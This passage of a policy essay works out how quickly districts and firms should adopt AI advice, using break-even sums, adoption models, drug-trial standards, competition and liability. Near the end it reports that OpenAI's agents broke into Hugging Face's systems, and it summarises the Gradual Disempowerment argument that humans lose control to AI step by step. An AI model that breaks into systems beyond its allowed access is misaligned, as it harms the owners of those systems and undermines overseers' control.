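If a bad schedule would do no lasting damage, districts should adopt a new schedule at once when the chance that it is bad is below a threshold of 50 per cent. Districts that see a 40 per cent chance should therefore still adopt it at once, because two bad years would do no more harm than missing two years of gains. If the lasting damage equals 16 years of gains, the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

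But universal adoption leaves no comparison group, so a bad schedule may go unnoticed for longer. If it takes six years, all 50 districts lose 6 + R each, or 300 + 50R in total. With a trial, five districts lose 2 + R each, or 10 + 5R. The trial therefore saves 290 + 45R if the schedule is bad and costs 90 if it is good, and it is the better plan when

p > 90/(380 + 45R)

| Lasting damage per district (R) | Threshold if errors take two years to notice either way | Threshold if they take six years without a comparison group |
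| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 24% |
| 4 | 25% | 16% |
| 16 | 10% | 8% |

Waiting makes sense when a mistake would do lasting damage, or when people would take longer to notice it if everybody made it together. Uncertainty alone is not a good reason to wait. The districts can also change R directly. If drains and stored seed reduced the lasting damage from 16 to 4, they could accept a much higher risk before a trial became worthwhile.

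A trial isn't always worth running either. If R is 16 and the schedule has a 90 per cent chance of being bad, the trial loses 80 on average, and the districts would need 16 years of expected gains to make up for it.

The assumption that the trial always identifies the better schedule is optimistic. With the same random variation in harvests as before, the difference in harvest between five districts and 45 has a standard error of about 5 units after two seasons. If the districts adopt whichever schedule did better in the trial, they will choose the wrong one about 5 per cent of the time when the true difference is 8 units, and about 27 per cent when it is 3.

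Wrongly rejecting a good schedule can lose much more benefit than delaying it. If the schedule would have served all 50 districts for 20 years, rejecting it after the two-year trial loses 900 district-years of benefit, ten times as much as the delay. When the schedule is good, a 10 per cent chance of this mistake therefore doubles the expected loss from the trial.

### How fast should adoption be?

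*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models the same choice for a whole economy, whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses (a "disaster"), but this becomes less likely with every year that passes without one. If a disaster happens, the sectors that have switched suffer damage, and some of them can't switch back. In the model, it is best to adopt the new technology gradually, typically slowly at first and faster later.

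An example in Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper starts with a 20 per cent chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot go back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come has fallen to about 8 per cent. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

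When a technology improves faster, it is best to adopt it more slowly, for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a few years' delay loses only a small share of them. By the model's formula, the first sectors should still adopt the faster-improving technology sooner, after about nine years rather than about 18, but adoption should then spread more slowly. After 40 years, about 30 per cent of sectors should be using it, compared with 78 per cent for the slower-improving one.

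This result depends on the damage being large and growing in proportion to the technology's capabilities. If the damage is smaller, faster progress can favour faster adoption. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. That may be true of a danger that researchers can study in a laboratory or a simulation, but not of one that appears only in the fields.

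In the model, the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should switch first. For the districts, this would mean starting where the soil drains well. Favourable sites would bias the trial, so the organisers could group districts with similar soil and draw lots within each group, choosing fewer from the groups most at risk.

Joshua Gans makes the opposite assumption about learning. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024), people discover harm only through use, and the chance of discovering it in the first of two periods equals the share of places that have adopted. Let b be the benefit per period, d the damage if the technology is harmful, and δ the weight people give to the second period. If adoption is reversible, everyone should adopt at once as long as the chance of harm is below

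(1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

The manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but its derivation gives a plus. Suppose b = 1, d = 2 and δ = 0.9, so that a good schedule gains 1 and a bad one loses 1 overall. The threshold is then about 66 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if people couldn't learn anything. Adopting a schedule that is more likely bad than good can be right, because people drop a bad one after one period but keep a good one.

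If adoption cannot be reversed but more can be learned about its effects, the best first step is to adopt in only some districts. With the same values and a 45 per cent chance of harm, Gans's model gives a first step of 31 of the 50 districts, whereas all 50 would adopt if nothing could be learned. At 52 per cent, it gives 23 districts, whereas none would adopt without the possibility of learning.

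For the districts, the weak point of this model is the assumption that full adoption always reveals the harm. In practice, full adoption would leave no districts for comparison. Suppose instead that any harm is certain to show when half the districts follow the schedule, and that the chance of it showing falls smoothly to zero as the rest join. Then the best first step is about 34 districts rather than 50, even if adoption is reversible and the chance of harm is only 30 per cent.

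*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns about a technology both from using it and as time passes. The firm decides how far to scale the technology up and can never scale it back. It knows at least as much as the regulator, and it gains more from success than society does or suffers less from failure. In this model, the best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up in each period and changes as the regulator learns more. It is also the only such policy that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

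The cap works because the firm is more eager than society. If even the firm prefers to go slower, society would too, so the regulator can safely let it. If the firm wants to go faster, that may be only because others would bear part of the harm. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), considers the case where learning comes only from use and recommends letting firms experiment freely up to a hard quota. It warns that under a simple tax, a long run without bad news could keep a firm just optimistic enough to continue when society would prefer to stop.

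A speed limit for the districts would resemble the yearly waves of ten, except that the size of each wave would depend on the results. The limit would be a maximum, so any district could wait. The argument for a limit is weaker when districts can easily go back to their old dates, because the model treats every step as permanent. The organisers also can't use the model to decide whether the first limit should be five districts or 25.

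The districts can apply the models according to how they would discover each harm. If a hydrologist can work out from existing records whether the schedule will raise the groundwater, the districts lose little by waiting a few months for the answer. If only a harvest can reveal the harm, they will learn nothing by waiting without planting, so a few districts should start this spring.

### Deadly diseases and drug trials

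Drug regulators face the same trade-off when they decide how much evidence to require. A stricter standard keeps out more useless drugs but also rejects or delays more good ones. The conventional standard allows a drug with no effect at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a trial.

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which standard would do the least harm for different diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy in their analysis, the best threshold was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent. By this measure, the usual standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer.

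Montazerhodjat and Lo's 2015 working paper explains the method. It assigns one loss to approving a useless drug, which it assumes has side effects, and another to rejecting a drug that works. Both losses depend on how severe the disease is. The method also counts the patients who receive an ineffective treatment during the trial, and chooses the trial size and approval threshold that minimise the total expected loss. A larger trial is worthwhile when the decision will affect more patients. The results depend on how one weighs death against side effects and on how likely the drug is to work before it is tested, but the usual standard also implies assumptions about both.

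The districts could vary their standard in the same way. Suppose 25 of them follow the new schedule for one season, 25 keep their old ones, and all adopt the new one if it is ahead by at least 3 units. A useless schedule would pass about 24 per cent of the time, which is close to the best false-positive rate for pancreatic cancer drugs. This standard would be reckless if the old schedules work well and the new one might ruin the soil, but it could be reasonable if the old schedules are failing and people are going hungry. A schedule that truly adds 3 units would still fail half the time, so the districts might require an even smaller lead.

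### The cost of keeping out Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of this vitamin blinds and kills many children. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life in the decade after 2002 because it did not approve the rice, or 2.04 million without discounting later years. They valued each year at US$500 and put the cost of the ten-year delay at about US$707 million. The estimate is this large even though they assumed that the rice would prevent only about 9 per cent of the illness and early death that vitamin A deficiency causes in India.

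It assumes the rice was ready in 2002. Critics objected that it was not, and that there are other ways to provide vitamin A. In *Golden Rice*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) reply that experienced breeders had expected it to be ready by then, and that regulation slowed the breeding by making it expensive to develop several versions in parallel. They add that other remedies have not ended vitamin A deficiency in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

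This reply doesn't show how much of the delay was due to regulation and how much to breeding difficulties. The undiscounted figure multiplies an annual saving of about 204,000 years of healthy life by ten years of delay, so if a usable rice could not have existed before 2007 under any rules, the loss would be half as large. Breeders also raised the beta-carotene content after the first prototype of 1999, so rice planted in 2002 might have helped less than later versions. Even so, losing several hundred thousand years of healthy life would be a very serious harm from caution.

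About 74 per cent of the health benefits in Wesseler and Zilberman's calculation are irreversible, because a child's lost life or sight can't be restored. Waiting can therefore do lasting damage too, so the irreversible harm from adoption is an argument for a trial only if the harm from waiting is easier to reverse. If each district that waits suffers lasting damage F when the schedule is good, the first break-even threshold becomes (2 + F)/(4 + R + F). With R = 16, it is 10 per cent when F = 0 and 50 per cent when F is also 16.

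Wesseler and Zilberman also calculated how high the costs feared by the Indian government must have been to justify the delay. They assumed an even chance that the fears would prove unfounded, and that the government expected to find out after ten years on average. In that case, feared costs of US$1.7 billion, or about US$199 million a year, would make waiting rational, even though the expected benefits were US$2.8 billion. The US$1.7 billion is not an estimate of any real danger from the rice.

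In their model, waiting becomes more attractive when the answer seems close. Opponents can therefore gain by raising a new doubt shortly before a decision, and could repeat this indefinitely. The organisers of a trial in the districts can guard against this by agreeing in advance that a new objection extends the trial only if it comes with something to measure and a deadline for measuring it.

### A trial that took three months

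Gathering evidence can take months rather than a decade. The RECOVERY trial of Covid-19 treatments enrolled its first patient in March 2020 and eventually involved most of Britain's large hospitals. Doctors randomly assigned patients to one of several existing drugs or to usual care alone. Within three months, the organisers reported that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Of the patients who received it, 22.9 per cent died within 28 days, compared with 25.7 per cent of those who did not. Among patients on ventilators, the figures were 29.3 and 41.4 per cent, which means about one life saved for every eight people treated.

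The trial also found that patients who needed no oxygen should not get the drug. They did not benefit and may have done worse. Of these patients, 17.8 per cent died on dexamethasone and 14.0 per cent died without it, although this difference could be due to chance.

Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, is an example of haste. American regulators authorised its emergency use against Covid-19 in March 2020 and withdrew the authorisation in June. In the RECOVERY trial, 27.0 per cent of the patients who received it died, compared with 25.0 per cent of those who did not. This result rules out any large benefit, though it does not prove that the drug killed people. Patients took the risk of side effects for nothing, and some of them could have joined trials of drugs that worked.

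RECOVERY was fast because its organisers kept the paperwork short, worked through hospitals that already belonged to one health service, and compared several drugs with the same group of patients on usual care. Its main outcome, death within 28 days, was also quick to measure. The districts cannot make a harvest come sooner, but they could agree on the lottery, the measurements and the compensation before any recommendation arrives, so that they don't miss a spring while negotiating. If a one-year trial could be as reliable as a two-year one, the threshold in the last row of the break-even table would fall from 8 to about 4 per cent.

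### Who waits and who goes first

The break-even calculation adds up gains and losses but doesn't account for who bears them. With R = 16, each of the five trial districts loses 18 if the schedule is bad, while each of the 45 waiting districts forgoes only 2 if it is good. A lottery gives every district the same chance of being in either group, but it doesn't help the five with salty fields. If all 50 districts shared the trial districts' losses, each would lose 1.8, and it would be fairer to ask a district to go first.

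Waiting districts also have a claim to the new schedule, and it grows stronger as evidence of the benefits accumulates. At the start, nobody knows whether these districts are missing anything. If the new schedule is clearly doing better after six seasons, the organisers can justify withholding it for longer only by naming a serious harm that could still appear, such as salt build-up. They should tell the waiting districts about the results and give them first place in the next wave.

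A district that has lost two harvests in a row to pests may reasonably prefer trying an untested schedule now to spending another year on the old one. The organisers can let it adopt the schedule outside the lottery and leave its harvests out of the comparison. A few exceptions do little harm to the trial, but many would leave too few districts to compare.

Many people dislike experiments even when they would accept either of the options being compared. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2019) asked 5,873 people in 16 studies to judge decisions in areas such as health care and poverty relief. People often approved of giving everybody policy A, or giving everybody policy B, but objected to assigning the two at random to find out which works better. More educated people and professionals in the relevant fields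 reacted the same way.

Other researchers doubt that people dislike experiments as such. In *Critical Condition* (2020), Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn found that people objected to a company's experiment no more than to the worst option in it. If that is generally true, organisers can win acceptance by testing only options that people would accept on their own.

Organisers who give an untested schedule to all 50 districts put people at risk without knowing which option is better, just as they would in a randomised trial. The objection to randomising is understandable, because it requires them to admit that they don't know. Farmers can fairly ask for a say in the trial, and they have at least as good a claim to a say in universal adoption.

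### What the whole package costs

Benefits are lost not only through delay but also because some districts follow weaker advice from a second model and others keep their old schedules. Suppose the best schedule adds 3 units a year to each district's harvest of 100. Over 20 years, adopting it everywhere at once would add 3,000 units. The table shows how much of this would be forgone under a thorough package that begins with an eight-season trial in half the districts.

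| Item | What the districts do | Cost over 20 years, in units of harvest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | 25 districts wait eight seasons | 600 |
| Weaker model | Ten districts then follow a second model, whose schedule adds 2 units instead of 3, for 12 years | 120 |
| Old schedules | Five districts keep them for the same 12 years | 180 |
| Duplicate systems | All districts pay for the second model, old seed and ditches, teaching and measurement, at an assumed 10 units a year | 200 |
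| Total | | 1,100 |

The package gives up 37 per cent of the possible gain, or about 1.1 per cent of the total harvest, and more than half of that is due to delay. A lighter package gives up less. Ten districts try the schedule for two seasons, then all but five districts adopt it, and nobody pays for a second model. If running costs are 5 units a year, this package reduces the gain by 610 units in total. Its trial is too short to confirm a gain of 3 units, but it has a good chance of revealing a large loss if there is one.

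Suppose a bad schedule reduces each adopting district's harvest by 8 units a year and does lasting damage worth 100 units per district. If all 50 districts adopt it and take six years to notice, they lose 7,400 units. If either package's trial reveals the loss after two seasons, the thorough package saves about 4,500 units and the lighter one about 6,200, because the lighter one exposes ten districts instead of 25. The thorough package is then worth the forgone benefits if the chance of such a schedule is above about 20 per cent, and the lighter one if it is above about 9 per cent.

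The lighter package therefore protects better against disaster and costs less. The larger trial measures small gains better, but the districts should pay for it only if knowing the exact gain would change what they do, for example because the new schedule needs expensive pumps.

These sums leave out one benefit of the weaker model. Gans argues that a dominant technology can advance so far before its harms appear that switching to a safer one becomes very difficult. He cites research on nuclear power, where military priorities shaped which reactors were developed and may have led away from safer and more efficient designs. He recommends public money for developing neglected kinds of AI even while one kind dominates. If that funding gave the districts a second model to use when the first one failed, it might be worth many times the 120 units in the table.

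Nobody can know the chance of a bad schedule exactly, especially when the advice is opaque, but the districts could start with an estimate from the model's record. If three of its last 20 schedules did serious harm elsewhere, 15 per cent is a reasonable first guess, which would justify the lighter package but not the thorough one. If the estimate is 5 per cent, neither package is worth the forgone benefits, and the districts might adopt the schedule at once, store the old seed and measure the groundwater every year.

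## Would competition allow slower and more varied adoption?

The districts can choose a cautious package only if holding back while others go ahead doesn't put them at too great a disadvantage. Rivals who gain an advantage by adopting first may force everyone to hurry. But if districts can read one another's results, each would rather let another take the risk, and too few will try anything.

### Racing ahead and hanging back

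Suppose two states are deciding whether to act on an AI's recommendation. In a race, a state that adopts it gains 2 units and the other state loses 3. In a shared trial, a state uses up 1 unit testing the recommendation and publishes the findings, which are worth 3 units to each state. A second trial adds no further benefit.

| | Race | Shared trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both wait | 0 each | 0 each |
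| Only one goes ahead | +2 for that state, −3 for the other | +2 for that state, +3 for the other |
| Both go ahead | −1 each | +2 each |

In the race, each state does 2 units better by adopting than by waiting, whatever the other does. So both adopt and get −1, though both would get 0 if both waited.

In the shared trial, each state would rather the other ran it. A state that runs the trial gets 2 units whatever the other does, while one that waits gets 3 if the other runs it and nothing if it doesn't. If they can't agree on who will run it, the stable outcome is that each does so with a probability of two thirds, and one time in nine neither does. Larger groups are more likely to end up with no trial. With 50 districts and the same payoffs, this happens about one time in three, because each district counts on the other 49.

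Even when somebody goes first, others may free-ride on the results, as in Callander and Harstad's model, instead of running a second trial that would make the findings more reliable.

We can tell whether a recommendation is closer to a race or a shared trial by asking what happens to those who don't follow it. Advice to pump more water from a shared aquifer creates a race, because it lowers the water level in the neighbours' wells. Much military advice also creates a race, as does advice that helps a bank trade a moment before other banks. Reading mammograms is close to a shared trial, since a Norwegian hospital loses nothing when a Swedish one adopts AI screening, and it can study the Swedish results. Much business advice falls in between. A company can test a recommendation and keep the findings secret so that rivals don't benefit from its work, but the rivals then have to repeat the test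 or copy the company without seeing the results.

The planting schedule has elements of both. Every district can learn from the first harvests, but an upstream district may take its neighbours' water, and all the districts sell grain in the same market.

### The agricultural treadmill

In 1958 the economist Willard Cochrane described what he called the treadmill, in which a market can push farmers into adopting a technology. According to an international assessment of agriculture published by Weltagrarbericht, farmers who adopt early earn a windfall because prices haven't fallen yet. When others follow, total production rises and prices drop. Farmers who still use the old technology then earn less for the same work, so they have to change too.

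Suppose each of the 50 districts harvests 100 units, sells them at a price of 1 each and has costs of 80, leaving an income of 20. The new schedule adds 3 units to a district's harvest at no extra cost. The districts supply the whole market, and people buy little more food when it gets cheaper, so each 1 per cent of extra supply lowers the price by 2 per cent.

| Districts on the new schedule | Price | Income on the new schedule | Income on the old schedule |
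| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 22.9 | 19.9 |
| 25 | 0.97 | 19.9 | 17.0 |
| 49 | 0.94 | 16.9 | 14.1 |

The windfall is gone by the time half the districts have switched. Every adopter ends up poorer than it was at the start, and the one district that held out ends up poorer still. Its harvest is only 3 per cent smaller than its neighbours', but its income is about a sixth lower because its costs haven't changed.

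Although farmers lose, consumers get more food for less money, which is a good reason not to protect farmers from every improvement. The problem for trials is that the treadmill works the same way even if the schedule is harmful. If salt appears only after ten harvests, the district that refused the schedule will have been right, but it may have sold its land by then. If the districts sell into a world market too large for them to affect, however, the price hardly moves and a district that holds out loses only the missing 3 units.

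Farmers who drop out don't necessarily have worse methods. *King and Cochrane* (Hutchins and De Marinis, 2025) uses the treadmill to examine why the Black share of US farm operators fell from 14 per cent in 1920 to 4 per cent in 1969. It links the decline to discrimination in policies on land, education and financial assistance. A farmer who can't get a loan can't buy the new machine, however well he farms. Market selection may therefore favour the practices of people with access to credit.

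Teigen, in *Agricultural Policy, Technology Adoption, and Farm Structure*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, used an economic model to test whether farm policy could stop this process. In the model, policy only delays the effects of a new technology. Fewer farms end up producing more at lower cost, with about the same profit per farm as before. A delay would not save every farm, but it is all that a trial needs.

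### Competition and human alternatives

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of argument to most of the economy, government and culture, where they expect AI to become a cheaper and better substitute for human work and judgement. Companies that keep strict human oversight would then fall behind those that hand decisions to AI. Governments would face similar pressure from rival states, especially in defence. People would give up their influence step by step, each time for a sensible local reason, even if no AI sought power.

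According to the argument, people stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over. A young farmer who thinks an AI will set the planting dates in five years has little reason to learn how to do it, so the old method could die out before the new one has proved itself. In the model by Zhong and colleagues, heavy AI use likewise won in a mixed population, though it slowed everyone's progress.

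Kulveit and colleagues also argue that cultural evolution has always limited the harm a custom could do, because customs needed living people to carry them on, and communities badly damaged by their customs tended to lose out to others. If AI systems can create and spread practices among themselves, a practice could survive without benefiting the people who live with it. Human welfare would then have less influence on which practices survive.

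The paper describes a mechanism but provides no measurements. Its conclusion depends on AI becoming able to replace people in nearly all such work, which would be a much larger change than 50 districts using a planting schedule. It also assumes that careful companies lose to their competitors, which is true only if the checks cost more than the mistakes they prevent, or if the mistakes come too late to affect the competition.

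The more worrying possibility is that competition favours companies that don't check AI advice, even when checking is the better policy. Suppose checking costs a company 3 units a year, while unchecked advice has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing a loss of 100. Checking is worth the cost because it prevents an average loss of 5 units a year. But a rival that doesn't check has about a 60 per cent chance of avoiding any such loss for ten years. If it does, it will look like the better-run company throughout, and investors who judge by recent profits would favour it.

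But competition can also reward testing. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, who leads work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gives the example of aircraft design. Engineers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of building one plane after another to see which ones crash, so bad designs fail before anyone flies in them. A manufacturer that tests well has an advantage over one that doesn't, as long as the test is quick and resembles real use.

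### Technologies that societies have held back

Competition doesn't always force people to adopt a technology. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa 2023) draws lessons from three of these cases, which Korzekwa's colleague Jeffrey Heninger investigated.

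The first is geoengineering. Cooling the Earth might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most of the research. The second is nuclear power. Italy banned it, and safety rules made it about ten times as expensive to build in the United States. The third is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made Covid-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner, but the first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

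Korzekwa thinks social norms accounted for much of the restraint, particularly where enforceable rules backed them. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the regulator would have lost its standing in medicine as well as paying a fine. He also notes that regulators get the blame when something they approve goes wrong but little credit when it goes well, and that nobody holds them to account for refusing something good.

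Estimates of what was at stake are rough. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the number of deaths due to the lack of Covid-19 challenge trials at between 100,000 and a million, while Korzekwa writes only of many thousands. He also questions whether anyone was strongly tempted to pursue these technologies, which is a more serious doubt. Nuclear power would have given a country cleaner air, but no company could have charged people for that benefit. He can't say whether the temptation in these cases was worth closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. A district that harvests more grain by following AI advice keeps the proceeds, so it may find the advice much harder to resist.

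These cases also differ from what the districts need, because holding back limited what people could learn. Opponents of geoengineering say that nobody has shown it to be safe, but they have also opposed the small experiments that could provide evidence. In nuclear power, building fewer plants meant fewer chances to try out designs and learn to build them cheaply. If the districts held back in this way, all 50 would keep their old schedules and never learn what benefits they were missing. Nuclear policy did at least vary between countries. France built many plants and Italy built almost none, so people can still compare the two.

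### How long rivals leave a choice

Dafoe argues that competition between societies limits such restraint. Technology only makes new ways of living possible, he says, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through." A society can ignore a useful technology until another society uses it to gain wealth or power. The first society then has to adopt the technology too or lose out.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. Its rulers restricted firearms in the seventeenth century and kept most foreigners out for about 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. Within 15 years the old regime had fallen, and Japan began to modernise as fast as it could. Gunsmiths had continued to make old-fashioned guns, and many villagers kept them to protect their crops, so Dafoe goes too far when he says that Japan had forgotten how to make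 guns. But Japan had fallen far behind, and it could do so for that long because it was an island.

He also mentions Britain, which kept small local power stations that suited its preference for local control. A national grid replaced them when they became too expensive.

Both delays were far longer than any trial of a planting schedule, and districts that want eight seasons need protection from competition for only that long. Dafoe also points out that military competition has declined, though fear of falling behind an adversary still influences governments. Whether competition leaves enough time for a trial depends on how fast an early lead becomes decisive. A district that adopts a better schedule three years late loses three years of somewhat better harvests, but a country that is equally late with a cyber weapon may be unable to recover.

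### Why slow adoption is not a trial

Most organisations have been slow to adopt AI even without restraints. About 22 per cent of US firms were using it in July 2026, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier, according to Census Bureau figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). If the share keeps growing by the logistic rule used earlier for the spread of practices, it will reach 50 per cent in about three and a half years and 90 per cent in about nine. These figures cover any use of AI, so the share of firms that act on advice they can't check may be much smaller.

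Slow adoption gives people time to look for harms, but it doesn't produce the fair comparison between adopters and non-adopters that they would need to recognise one. Firms choose when to start, so early adopters may do better for reasons unrelated to the recommendation, as districts that volunteered for a trial might.

Researchers can correct for some of this afterwards by comparing how much each firm changed when it adopted AI with how much other firms changed over the same period. This works if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, which is doubtful when firms tend to adopt AI just as they expand or get into trouble.

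Firms also use different models in different ways, and nobody collects the results. A firm that loses money by following an AI's advice has little reason to tell its competitors, so they may repeat the mistake. Records of who uses AI can be wrong too. Fortune (2026) reports that workers, particularly younger ones, increasingly admit to quietly undermining their employers' AI rollouts. If half the staff ignore the advice, it is hard to tell from a firm's results whether the advice is good.

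A supplier could often turn slow adoption into a trial at little cost. Suppose 1,000 farms sign up for an AI advice service that can take only 500 in its first year. Instead of serving the first to apply, the supplier could draw lots within each district and record everyone's harvest. If chance differences between farms in the same district have a standard deviation of 20 units, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be about 1.3 units after one season, small enough to detect a gain of 3. The 50 districts needed eight seasons to detect a gain of that size. However, a lottery among neighbouring farms would not measure any effect they have on one another, such as causing a water shortage.

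### Restraint among AI companies in 2026

The companies that build AI are in something closer to a race, and Anthropic has reasoned as a state in the race example would. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

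Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless paused some work that summer. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported. So companies can pause despite competition, at least when something has visibly gone wrong in their own systems. These pauses are much weaker evidence that companies would wait years because of a harm that might never appear.

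Some of their leaders have asked for a slower pace. Fortune reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, urged governments in June to build regulatory mechanisms to slow the technology. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. No company promised to slow down alone, which is harder than admitting evaluators because the company would risk falling behind its rivals.

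The US government has not imposed a slower pace. In June President Trump set up a 30-day national security review for the most advanced models, but companies can choose whether to take part. In September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

All this concerns building models, and most people who follow AI advice are under less pressure to keep up with competitors. A clinic in Nairobi can keep using last year's model while it collects results, provided the supplier still offers it. The race between developers affects the clinic mainly by shortening the time each model stays available. If developers released models more slowly, trials would have more time to finish before the model they are testing is withdrawn.

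### Shared rules on pace

If the race is the problem, rivals can try to slow down together. Suppose the two states face the same choice every year, and each promises to wait as long as the other does. A state that breaks its promise gains 2 units in the first year but loses 1 in every later year, because the other stops waiting too. Keeping the promise is the better choice if a state values next year's results at more than two thirds of this year's. If a breach takes two years to discover, that threshold rises to 82 per cent. If the first state to adopt would gain a permanent lead, the threat of retaliation may not deter it at all.

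Agreements are easier to keep when people can see what others are doing. Anyone can see from the road whether a district has sown its fields, but it is much harder to find out whether a bank follows an AI's advice. Companies that privately agreed to adopt AI slowly might also break competition law, so a public authority would usually have to set the rule. It could limit how fast companies adopt AI and adjust that limit as the evidence changes.

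An agreement also has to deal with those who stay outside it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries that hadn't joined. Richer countries later paid poorer ones to switch. AI Impacts lists these chemicals as a plausible case of restraint but hasn't investigated it. Manufacturers could develop substitutes, which made the agreement easier to accept than one requiring a long wait for trial results would be.

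Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and that countries that hold back may watch less cautious ones grow richer. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps. Their warning is another argument for the lighter package, which districts are more likely to keep to because it gives up about 20 per cent of the possible gain instead of 37.

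### Liability and payments

Even without an agreement, liability could remove the reason to race. In the example, each state that adopts gains 2 units and does 3 units of damage to the other. A state that expects to pay for more than two thirds of the damage would lose by adopting. But if victims can prove their case only half the time, the expected payment is 1.5 units, and both states will adopt as before.

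It is hard to prove what caused a harm when it appears after ten years and nobody understands the advice that led to it. A comparison group would therefore help the courts as well as the farmers. Unlimited liability could also discourage trials. The first district to test a schedule takes a risk that benefits everybody, so it would be reasonable to protect registered trials from ruinous claims and compensate victims from a common fund.

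Payments are better suited to the shared trial, where the places that go first need help with the cost. Payments can also keep alternatives in use. In the treadmill case, if five districts keep their old schedules and 45 adopt the new one, each of the five earns about 2.8 units less than an adopter. The 45 could make up the difference by paying about 0.3 units each, less than 2 per cent of their income.

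The five districts should receive a fixed sum for keeping the old schedule, based on the average gap in income, so that they still gain by farming well. A higher guaranteed price for grain would make the larger harvest more attractive. Teigen's model suggests that policies meant to keep farmers in business can similarly encourage more farms to switch to the new technology than the market can support, so that some close anyway after paying for the switch.

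Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing revenue from AI to pay for human participation in important sectors, but they worry that people who live on such payments would depend on the government that makes them. With five districts in 50, the danger is small, and a contract that lasts as long as the trial would reduce it further.

### Buyers who insist on a second supplier

Large buyers can preserve variety without asking anyone to slow down. When IBM developed its personal computer around 1980, it wanted more than one source for the processor, and Intel licensed its design to a rival, AMD. No single company could then cut off IBM's supply. A state that buys AI advice for 50 districts could similarly use two suppliers, randomly assigning 30 districts to one and 20 to the other. It could then offer the better supplier a larger share of the next contract, so that the two compete on results.

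A single farm is too small to demand this, and it would gain little by choosing the less popular supplier on its own. The state gains more because it can use what it learns in all 50 districts. But AMD's chips followed Intel's design, so a flaw in that design could have appeared in both companies' chips. Two AI suppliers may also give similar advice, especially if one has built its service on the other's model. The state should test how often the two make the same mistakes before it pays for both, and keep a few districts that buy from neither.
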